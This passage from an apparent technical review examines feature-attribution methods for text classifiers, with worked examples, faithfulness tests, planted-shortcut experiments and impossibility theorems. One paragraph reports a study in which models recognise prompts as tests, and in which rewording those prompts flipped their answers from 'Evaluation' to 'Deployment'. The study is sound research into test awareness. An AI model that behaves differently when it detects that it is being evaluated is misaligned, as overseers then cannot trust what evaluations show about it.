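Extreme averages often come from patterns with few matches. Rodriguez Perez (2023) encountered this problem in *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*, a Baylor University master's project that looked for suspicious wording in online escort advertisements. For each n-gram, Rodriguez Perez added the token scores within each occurrence, then recorded the average and standard deviation of these sums and the number of occurrences. In the project's worked example, an n-gram occurs three times, with scores of 0.1, −0.8 and 1.2. The average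 is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.58, which is compatible with no effect.

The ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring 6-grams in the test advertisements each occurred only once. Rodriguez Perez found that frequent tokens had much more consistent average scores between the training and test data, and therefore repeated the ranking using only 6-grams that occurred at least ten times.

This ranking and further checks showed that the classifier relied strongly on one token, the placeholder that the project had substituted for phone numbers. The cause was the labels, which a program had assigned without expert review. The program linked advertisements that shared contact details and labelled a linked group as risky if it contained two or more different phone numbers, or if its locations suggested suspicious travel. In the test data, advertisements labelled risky contained 0.97 phone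 placeholders on average, compared with 0.43 for the rest. Two placeholders joined by "or" appeared repeatedly among the classifier's most confident predictions.

Rodriguez Perez describes this outcome as unfavourable for interpretation. It reveals little about trafficking, but it is useful for debugging because it exposed a fault in the labels that the classifier had learned to exploit.

The size of the scores is less certain, because the project's formula divides each token's summed score by the length of its vector of coordinate scores. Two tokens with coordinate scores of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.009, 0.003) would both score about 1.26, even though the first contributed a hundred times as much. If the code follows the formula, the averages measure how far a token's coordinate scores agree in sign rather than how much the token contributed.

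Minimum counts can be misleading too. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde required at least 10 occurrences per token and an average of at least five transcripts. Their counts add up occurrences across all five versions of the classifier, which scored the same transcripts, so "something" has a count of 25 but occurs only five times in the texts. Retraining the classifier helps measure variation between training runs, but it adds no new examples of the word.

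### Patterns chosen for their scores

A researcher who tries many patterns and reports the highest scores will find some high scores by chance. If 1,000 patterns have no effect and each pattern's average score has a standard error of about 0.1, the highest average will typically be about 0.32, more than three standard errors above 0. That pattern would look highly significant if tested on its own. Choosing patterns on one part of the data and scoring them on another avoids this problem.

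Choosing patterns by eye carries the same risk. Sundararajan and colleagues found "how many", "total number" and "charles" by looking at highlights on individual questions. Running `\b(how many|total number)\b` and `\bcharles\b` on new questions would show how often each pattern occurs and whether its score is consistent.

Among 163 tokens in the dementia study, those with the highest average scores included "reach" (+0.25) and "out" (+0.18), and those with the lowest included "okay" (−0.52) and "lid" (−0.14). Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde recalculated the scores for one version of the classifier with a variant of SHAP. Of the 20 most extreme tokens, only 11 had the same sign with both methods, about as many as expected by chance. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect the picture's vocabulary, conversational words and transcription habits, and warn against reading them as signs of dementia.

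Jacobs-Harukawa (2022), in *Learning from Machines*, used integrated gradients to compare the language of US presidential campaigns on Facebook. There were 829 advertisements from the Sanders and Warren campaigns. "Campaign" and "donate" scored high for Sanders, and "grassroots movement" and "chip in" scored high for Warren. "Chip in" shows why phrases are useful, since "chip" and "in" would each mean little in a list of single words.

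To find out which scores differed from 0, Jacobs-Harukawa calculated them 30 times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. This measures how sensitive the scores are to small disturbances in one trained network, but it doesn't correct for choosing the highest scores or show whether they would hold for other advertisements. For the word lists, the study also rescaled each advertisement's scores to add up to 1, which inflates them when the total is close to 0.

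Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) describe the most thorough selection procedure in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*. They looked for keywords that characterise eight types of web text, such as news-like narratives, opinions and how-to guides, in a collection of 38,760 documents. They split the documents at random into training and validation sets, trained a multilingual XLM-R classifier, and scored the validation documents with integrated gradients. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified document, then averaged each word's scores for the class. They repeated this process 100 times and kept only words selected in more than 60% of the runs and found in more than five documents.

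Many of the keywords make sense, such as "recipe", "tips" and "ingredients" for how-to guides and "question", "forum" and "answer" for interactive discussions. On average, 82 of a class's top 100 keywords did not appear on the other classes' lists. For spoken texts, no word passed the 60% threshold, and the classifiers' average F1 score was only 0.26.

However, stability across runs doesn't guarantee that a keyword describes the class in general. "Psalms" was the top keyword for opinion texts, and 94% of runs selected it. All the runs drew on the same collection, so a group of religious blogs could make the word a reliable clue there but not elsewhere. The averages also exaggerate how strongly a word usually counts, because they include only occurrences that reached a document's top 20. A word that scores 0.5 in ten documents and 0 in ninety would average 0.5, not 0.05.

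### Wording that isn't there

A classifier can also respond to the absence of a phrase. In the small model, the text "bad" has a logit of −2, and adding "not" would raise it to +2. The missing "not" has no token and therefore no score, so by completeness the whole −2 goes to "bad".

A regular expression can find texts that lack a phrase, but the missing phrase has no word scores to add up. This probably matters for the trafficking classifier. The 1,000 advertisements it scored as riskiest averaged 717 characters, while those it classified as safe with the most confidence averaged 222. Short advertisements often contain no phone number, and the scores can't show how much this absence contributed to the prediction. Inserting a phone placeholder and running the classifier again would measure the effect directly.

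### Controls

A pattern score needs a baseline. The simplest one replaces each match with a random span of the same number of tokens from the same text. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high an average can get by chance. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), which studies classifiers of DNA sequences, points out that an earlier audit of the field included random baselines in its guidelines but reported its own results without one.

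Random spans are a weak control for "not bad" because most consist of words such as "of the", and almost any phrase with an adjective would score higher. Phrases that are about as frequent as "not bad" and contain similar kinds of words are a fairer comparison. Another control is to score the same matches with an untrained network. If the pattern stands out there too, its score may reflect the length of the embedding vectors or the position of the words rather than what the classifier learned.

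*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) uses such controls on a similar problem, with genes in place of words. Its classifier sorts tumour samples into 33 types from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy. The genes with the highest gradient-times-input scores had 54 significant links to known groups of related genes, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar activity levels.

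Genes ranked by average activity, which requires no classifier, also had more links than the random genes, and so did genes ranked by the scores of an untrained network. The extra links are therefore weak evidence that the scores had found what the classifier relies on. A list of keywords that looks sensible for its class is weak evidence for the same reason. Word counts alone would probably place "ingredients" high on a list for how-to guides, and Rönnqvist and colleagues note that their keywords resemble those that earlier studies found by other methods.

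Grundy then replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classifier's margin for the type fell.

| How the ten genes were ranked | Fall in the margin, in logits |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Gradient times input or integrated gradients on an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | below 1 |
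| Random genes with similar activity | below 1 |

The trained classifier's scores did best, so they contain information that the other rankings lack. But the untrained network's ranking produced about two thirds of the effect. If Grundy had compared integrated gradients only with random genes, the whole difference would have seemed to come from training.

Retraining the classifier with other random seeds shows whether a pattern depends on one training run. In Grundy's study, the sets of top genes from different seeds had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared genes divided by the number in either set) of 0.23. For two sets of equal size, that means they share about 37% of their genes.

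*Causal Integrated Gradients*, which also uses gene data, reports more reassuring results. A gene's position in the ranking by ordinary integrated gradients typically varied by about 10 percentage points between seeds, compared with 28 for random rankings. Both findings can be true because a shift of a few percentage points hardly affects a ranking of thousands of genes but can remove a gene from the top ten.

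A few seeds may not be enough to tell whether a result is stable. In the DNA study, the results for one protein differed by only 0.009 over three training runs, which made it look the most stable. Two more runs gave values 0.17 lower, even though the classifier's performance changed by at most 0.004.

The most direct control is to replace the pattern in held-out texts. If $x_m$ is a text with a match and $x'_m$ is the same text with neutral wording in its place, the average effect is

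$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[F(x_m) - F(x'_m)\big].$$

Replacing a matched phrase and comparing the outputs takes only two runs of the classifier per match. For example, replacing "terribly" with "extremely" would test Du and colleagues' explanation of their network's error. The replacement should fit the sentence, because clumsy wording can change the output by itself. Replacing a control phrase in the same texts helps measure that effect.

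The result can differ from the pattern score. For "very bad" in "not very bad", $D$ is +1 but the word scores sum to −1, because the effect of the phrase depends heavily on "not".

Singh and Chaudhary ran a looser version of this test. They collected phrases with high and low scores into a dictionary, then had a language model use it to rewrite 200 prompts that the models tended to recognise as tests. Rewriting alone changed the answer from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" for 59.5% of the prompts with the smaller Phi-3 model and 48% with the larger one. But the instructions also told the rewriting model to replace artificial names, remove phrases such as "Evaluate the following" and imitate real messages, which could have changed the answers without the dictionary. Repeating the test with the same instructions but randomly chosen phrases would show how much the attribution scores contributed.

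## Testing whether scores reflect the classifier

Replacing a phrase and rerunning the classifier tests the score of one pattern. Researchers test a whole set of word scores similarly, by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes.

### Removing the highest-scoring words

The most common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues codified in 2020, as Sarpong and Commey recount. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the classifier gives to a class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that score highest for that class. Then

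$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those words remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good signs, because the prediction then fails without the selected words and survives on them alone.

In the small model, "not very bad" has a 73.1% probability of being positive.

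| Words selected | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.684 | 0.231 |
| "bad" | 0.231 | 0.612 |
| "very" | −0.150 | 0.231 |
| "not" and "very" | 0.612 | 0.231 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.231 | −0.150 |

If a method selects one word, "not" is the best choice on both measures, though "very" ties with it on sufficiency. If it selects two, the best pair for comprehensiveness is "not" and "very", because removing them leaves "bad" on its own, but the best pair for sufficiency is "not" and "bad", because "not bad" is even more positive than the full phrase. Leave-one-out gives "bad" +1 and "very" −1, so it would select "not" and "bad". This pair has lower comprehensiveness than "not" and "very", even though the leave-one-out scores are correct by their own definition.

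Both measures use only the ranking of the words. Sarpong and Commey also describe infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues that tests the size of the scores. For a text, it removes random sets of words $S$ and compares the sum of their scores with the actual change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S} A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x\setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This test suits phrase scores because the sum over $S$ is a phrase score when $S$ is a phrase. The result depends on which sets of words the test removes. If it removes single words from "not very bad", the squared errors for integrated gradients are 4, 0.25 and 2.25, while leave-one-out has no error. If it removes all three words at once, integrated gradients has no error and leave-one-out has a squared error of 9.

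### Inputs the classifier never saw

Hooker and colleagues (2019) raised the main objection to these tests. A review without its adjectives is unlike the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", masks the highest-scoring inputs throughout the dataset, trains a new classifier on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random masking. Because the new classifier is trained on masked examples, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. A companion test, KAR, keeps only the highest-scoring inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests, but note that it requires a lot of computation because every point on the accuracy curve needs another training run.

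However, retraining produces a different classifier. Suppose the original relies on ratings such as "3 out of 10", and a faithful method ranks them first. A classifier trained without the ratings can learn from words such as "dull" instead and may be almost as accurate. The small drop in accuracy would count against the scores, even though they were right about the original classifier. ROAR therefore partly measures how much other information the dataset contains.

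Another option is to train the model from the start on texts with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claims that baselines with removed words therefore resemble what its diffusion model, Steerling-8B, saw in training. Training a model of this kind hides each token with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the model, unlike BERT, learns from texts with any proportion of their tokens hidden. But training hides tokens at random, while a faithfulness test hides the most informative ones together, which rarely happens by chance in a long text. A classifier built on such a model could also become worse at handling masked texts if developers fine-tune it only on complete ones.

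Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, fill the gaps with new words. A second language model, the editor, writes them. To train it, they hide 5% to 50% of a text's tokens, tell the editor the text's label and have it reproduce the original. The test has four steps:

1. Hide the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Give the editor the remaining text and the classifier's second most likely label, and let it fill the gaps.
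3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. If the label has not changed, hide another 10% and repeat, up to a limit of 50%.

Scores count as more faithful if the editor needs fewer gaps to change the label.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Google's Gemma-2b language model, one fine-tuned on each task and one fine-tuned only to follow instructions. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. Deleting words from SST-2 sentences made 20% to 81% of them unfamiliar to the instruction-following version, depending on the attribution method. Mask tokens made at least 93% unfamiliar, while only 1% to 11% of the editors' texts were unfamiliar.

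For the fine-tuned version, no kind of replacement made more than 2.3% of texts unfamiliar. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh infer that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged inputs. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's knowledge of ordinary language, so the model may have become worse at detecting strange text. Their comparison of rankings is more reassuring, because with the fine-tuned version the attribution methods ranked similarly under deletions, masks and edits. With the instruction-following version, only the three editors produced similar rankings. The objection therefore seems most serious for prompted language models.

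The table shows the average share of a text's tokens that the test had to hide to change the label, on SST-2 with the smallest editor. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| | Fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 33.4% | 41.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
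| Random order | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Integrated gradients did no better than a random order, but the settings were unfavourable. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five steps. They also computed scores for each label separately and divided each set by its norm before subtracting one from the other. If two words score (2, 0) for one label and (1, 0) for the other, both sets become (1, 0) and the difference disappears. They rescaled the KernelSHAP scores in the same way, and KernelSHAP also did about as badly as chance. For the other methods, they computed scores directly for the difference between the labels. The results are therefore weak evidence about integrated gradients as people normally compute it.

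Another drawback of fluent edits is that they add evidence as well as remove it. An editor can turn a positive review negative by writing "awful" into almost any gap. Scores can therefore do well on this test by marking good places to insert new words, even though the words originally in those places may not have supported the prediction.

### Planted shortcuts

If researchers know in advance which words a classifier relies on, they can check the scores without removing anything. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts in real datasets. They used SST2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and planted three types of shortcut:

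- **Single token:** one invented token, #0 or #1, determines the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To create an example, they drew a text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. The two tokens of a pair were at most 50 tokens apart. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

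They then trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each enlarged dataset and tested them on texts that all contained the shortcut. These classifiers were all at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right only 50% of the time. This shows that the classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets used the shortcut and that the other words could not have predicted the labels. Training on the enlarged datasets lowered accuracy on the ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points.

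The main measure was precision, the share of planted tokens among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}.$$

$D$ is the set of test texts. Bastings and colleagues list eight configurations of integrated gradients, which combine two outputs (logit or probability), two baselines (zero, or a mask token for BERT and an unknown token for the LSTM) and two step counts (100 or 1,000). The table shows their precision figures for 1,000 steps, averaged over the three datasets. The results for 100 steps are mostly similar.

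| | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients: logit, zero | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients: logit, mask or unknown | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
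| Integrated gradients: probability, zero | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients: probability, mask or unknown | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LIME, unknown token, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm found nearly every planted token in BERT but often missed one of the two in the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that let information bypass them. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. A method that finds every single-token shortcut can still fail when the shortcut is a pair. On the LSTM for IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context.

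For integrated gradients on BERT, Bastings and colleagues got the best results by attributing the logit with a mask baseline. A padding baseline was usually worse. Using more steps helped only when they attributed probabilities with a mask baseline on the context shortcut, where precision on SST2 rose from 0.37 to 0.48. Even with the best configuration, a reader would have to go down to about the 109th token, on average, to find both tokens of the context shortcut for BERT on IMDB. With the gradient norm, the top two were enough.

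On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine classifiers, to two decimals. Bastings and colleagues conclude that the number of steps makes no difference in this case. A possible reason is that BERT brings each token's combined vector to a standard scale before the first layer, so shrinking the vector has no effect until it is almost exactly zero. If the experiment shrank the combined vectors, BERT in effect received the same text at every step. The scores would then be little more than rounding errors and would add up to almost 0, which a completeness check would detect.

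How the coordinates were combined mattered as much as the attribution method. Averaging a token's slopes instead of taking their norm reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

Unfamiliar inputs may also have affected LIME's results. On BERT for SST2 with the context shortcut, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it hid words with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that precision was lower with the mask token because fine-tuning used the unknown token but never the mask token.

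The protocol provides unusually strong evidence about which tokens matter, but it doesn't test whether their scores have the right sign or size. The gradient norm has no sign, so its success on BERT doesn't make it suitable for phrase scores. The planted tokens weren't in the pretraining data, which could make their gradients unusual. Planting existing words would test this, and Bastings and colleagues say such words would work if no text in the data contradicts the rule. All figures come from one training run per classifier.

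### Classifiers with nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, took the opposite approach and trained classifiers on 20-token texts with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the classifiers performed at about chance level.

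For every test text, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token scored highest and its position. They then used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far these choices were from an even spread. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows their results averaged over the three datasets. The version of integrated gradients that they multiplied by the input is probably the standard method, as in Kamp's earlier study with Beinborn and Fokkens.

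| Distance from an even spread | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Identity, BERT | Identity, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest bias towards certain positions. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. Kamp and colleagues describe a trade-off between position bias, which was stronger in BERT, and bias towards particular tokens, which was stronger in ModernBERT, but two models are weak evidence that this trade-off is general.

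The scores could be right despite these preferences. A classifier trained on random labels must still produce an output for every text, and it might do so by giving most weight to the first token. A faithful method should then rank that token highest. The differences between methods are better evidence, since the methods were applied to the same classifiers. LIME measures the effect of removing tokens, and its top-ranked tokens were spread more evenly across positions than the plain gradient's. This suggests that the plain gradient exaggerated the importance of some positions, although random noise in LIME's scores would also spread out its top-ranked tokens.

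Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not distinguish the plain gradient from the other methods, with every method scoring between −0.07 and 0.01. (The study's prose swaps the definitions of the two measures, but its formulas match those above.) Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measures can't detect such preferences in classifiers that have learned nothing. A simpler explanation is that the study measured the probability of the labelled class, and the labels were random. If removing a token raises the probability of one class by 0.3, the labelled class gains 0.3 in about half of such texts and loses 0.3 in the other half, so the average is near 0 even when the token matters a great deal. Measuring the probability of the predicted class instead would avoid this cancellation.

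Kamp and colleagues also tested real sentences. They trained classifiers to recognise statements about causes, using texts made of three causal or three non-causal sentences. Each set of three appeared in all six orders, so every sentence appeared equally often in each position. The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. With BERT, the top token fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. The design rules out sentence content as the cause, but BERT itself may give more weight to the end of a text.

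### Different training runs

The position preferences also varied between the ten training runs. On the random-label data, the average distance between two runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. On the causal sentences, it was only 0.03 to 0.15, depending on the method. The distances are smaller partly because the second test distinguishes three sentences instead of 20 tokens. Classifiers are also more likely to learn the same thing from a real task, because with random labels each run can learn a different arbitrary rule.

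Integrated gradients always gives the same scores for a fixed classifier, so any variation between runs must come from differences between the classifiers. Two classifiers can make the same predictions based on different words. In a review that contains both "dull" and "3 out of 10", one may rely on the adjective and the other on the rating, and faithful scores should then differ. Zafar and colleagues' test favors methods whose scores overlap between two trained models, so it can penalize a method for correctly showing that the models differ.

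Scores from one run are enough for debugging the classifier a developer plans to use, but claims about the task or the texts need several runs. So do claims about attribution methods, since a ranking of methods could change with a new seed.

### Agreement between methods and measured effects

Agreement between methods on which words matter does not necessarily confirm their scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model. They obtained 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features out of many. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features. One probe was linear and the other had one hidden layer. They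 then used attribution methods to score the features for each probe.

To measure actual effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed. The table shows how well the average scores of 116 features correlated with these changes.

| | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
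| Linear probe: SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: its weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network probe: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network probe: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network probe: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

On the network probe, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. On the linear probe, the three methods give identical scores because all of them reduce to the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline, yet those scores correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for measuring effects.

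That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that the methods misrepresent the probes. The scores explain a probe's output, while the effects come from GPT-2, and a probe can use a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use. The scores for the linear probe are exactly right, so the mismatch must come from comparing the probe with GPT-2.

The results for direction have another problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

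$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar{a}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar{a}_j$ its average activity in 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ its average activity in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the two averages should differ only by chance. A feature with a weight of +2 and averages of 0.48 and 0.50 would score −0.04, even though more of it always makes the probe's output more positive. The sign of the average score is therefore mostly noise, which probably explains why the plain weights predicted direction so much better. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but their correlations with the direction of effects were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network, counting only active features.

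Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 when the edit added a clause with clear sentiment and 0.52 when it deleted the only sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features. For the linear probe, the reason may be simpler. A feature that becomes inactive gets the same score as in any other sentence where it is inactive, so the score doesn't show that the feature changed. The result for additions is also less impressive than it looks, because average scores, which are the same for every sentence, reached 0.79 too.

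Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, integrated gradients and removing inputs both ranked the clerks' notes first. As a third check, the study changed attributes of the cases, and the model responded most to the number of prior cases and less to race. Integrated gradients depends on a baseline and a path, while changing an attribute needs neither, so one mistake is less likely to affect all the checks. But the notes had an obvious advantage in this model because the study extracted its outcome labels from them, so notes on earlier hearings also describe what had already been decided.

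### Stating the assumptions

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution scores. They argue that every method depends on assumptions, which they group into five choices:

- what it means for an input to be absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- which perturbations count as nearby
- what quantity a method such as relevance propagation passes back through the network.

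They think it is a problem for scores to change with the baseline only when a study doesn't name its baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones.

Studies of text classifiers need to report more than the name of the attribution method. In the planted-shortcut experiment, integrated gradients on BERT found 80% of the single tokens with one configuration and 43% with another. A reader needs to know at least which output the study explained, the baseline, the number of steps, how the study combined coordinates into word scores, and whether it rescaled those scores.

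In two items on the checklist, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several kinds of test and ask authors to report where the results disagree. They base this on work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method one test ranks highest often ranks lowest on another.

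## What can be inferred about a model from its scores

A reader who sees a high positive score for "not bad" in a film review might conclude any of three things.

| Claim | What it means for "not bad" | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The phrase accounts for part of the difference between this review's output and the baseline's | A stated output and baseline, and scores that pass the completeness check and stay the same with more steps |
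| Effect | Changing the phrase would change the output | Runs of the classifier on changed texts |
| Data | Positive reviews really use the phrase more often than negative ones | Counts in labelled texts, and labels that mean what they are supposed to mean |

Integrated gradients directly supports only the claim that its scores divide a total among the words, where the total is the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Completeness fixes that total but not how the method divides it, so a different set of scores could be just as correct.

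### When the score and the effect differ

Removing "bad" from "not very bad" lowers the logit from 1 to 0, because "not very" is neutral on its own. A reader might expect the logit to rise instead, since "bad" has a score of −0.5.

A score of zero can mislead too, because the word may still affect the logit. If the coefficient 4 in the small model becomes 5, the logit for the full phrase is 2, and the scores for "not", "very" and "bad" are +2.5, −0.5 and 0. Yet removing "bad" lowers the logit by 2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

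A word's score can differ from the effect of removing the word for the same reason that a phrase's sum can. When words interact only in pairs, the score includes half of the word's interactions with other words, while removing the word takes away all of them. The effect is therefore the score plus half of the interactions. For "bad", the interactions are −1 with "very" and +4 with "not", so the score is −0.5 and the effect is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1. If the interaction with "not" is +5 instead, the score is 0 and the effect is 0 + 2 = +2. The interactions can't be determined from the score alone, so the effect could have any size and either sign.

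### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result about methods that are complete and linear. Their definition of linearity, which differs slightly from that of Sundararajan and colleagues, requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score equals the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

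The theorems treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly. They may use any rule to decide, including a partly random one, as long as it uses only the scores. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises", and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls". Both are measured on the model for which the rule does worst. A coin flip gets 0.5 on each, and always answering "falls" gets 0 and 1, so guessing always gives a total of 1. The main theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can do better:

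$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

The theorem has two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour inside that range, it must include models that behave this way there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

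The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Each has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, so by completeness its score is $f(1) - f(0)$. Between 0.9 and 1.1, model A follows $f(x) = x$ and model B follows $f(x) = 2 - x$. Both equal 1 at the actual input, where A rises and B falls. A straight line connects each model's value at 0.9 to a value of 1 at the baseline, so both models score 0. Any rule based only on the score must therefore output "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right about B with probability $p$ and about A with probability $1-p$, which add up to 1.

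Moving the baseline value of A to 6 would give it a score of −5 without changing anything near the input. The same construction can produce any score for any local behaviour. Because integrated gradients is linear, the construction also works for models with many inputs, where we can add a separate function of each other input. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for groups of inputs, which could be the 768 coordinates of a word's embedding.

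The theorem limits what a reader can infer from scores like those of integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorem is a worst-case result. A rule could be right about nearly every network people train and still fail the test if the set of possible models included one pair like A and B. So a score can't guarantee a conclusion about local behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show how often the conclusion is wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is exactly the score divided by the input's distance from the baseline.

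The theorem also concerns small changes to continuous inputs, whereas people edit texts by removing or replacing whole words. The models in the proof have no interactions, so a word's score equals the effect of removing it by replacing it with the baseline. The errors for "bad" in the small model arise instead because "bad" interacts with "not" and "very".

Replacing a word with another word is closer to the case the theorem covers, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. Suppose two classifiers only add up word effects. Both assign 0 to the mask token and −1 to "bad", but the first assigns −2 to "awful" and the second assigns +2. With a mask baseline, "bad" scores −1 in both, yet replacing it with "awful" lowers the first classifier's output by 1 and raises the second's by 3.

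Bilodeau and colleagues present the plain gradient as a more reliable guide when changes to the input are small enough. For a single model, this is true by the definition of a slope. But in their proof, they choose the size of the change after fixing the model, while their proposition requires one size that works for all models in the set. A rich set has no such size, because a model can be flat close to the input and steep just beyond.

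They also try to show that the problem affects typical models, not only the worst ones. They consider functions of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, draw $a$ at random from a normal distribution, and conclude that the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the functions. However, the proof assumes that the baseline values average 0, which the proposition doesn't mention. With $n=2$, the signs disagree for 31% of the functions when the baselines are −0.8 and +0.8 in equal shares, but for only 2% when the single baseline is +0.8.

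### Experiments on eight datasets

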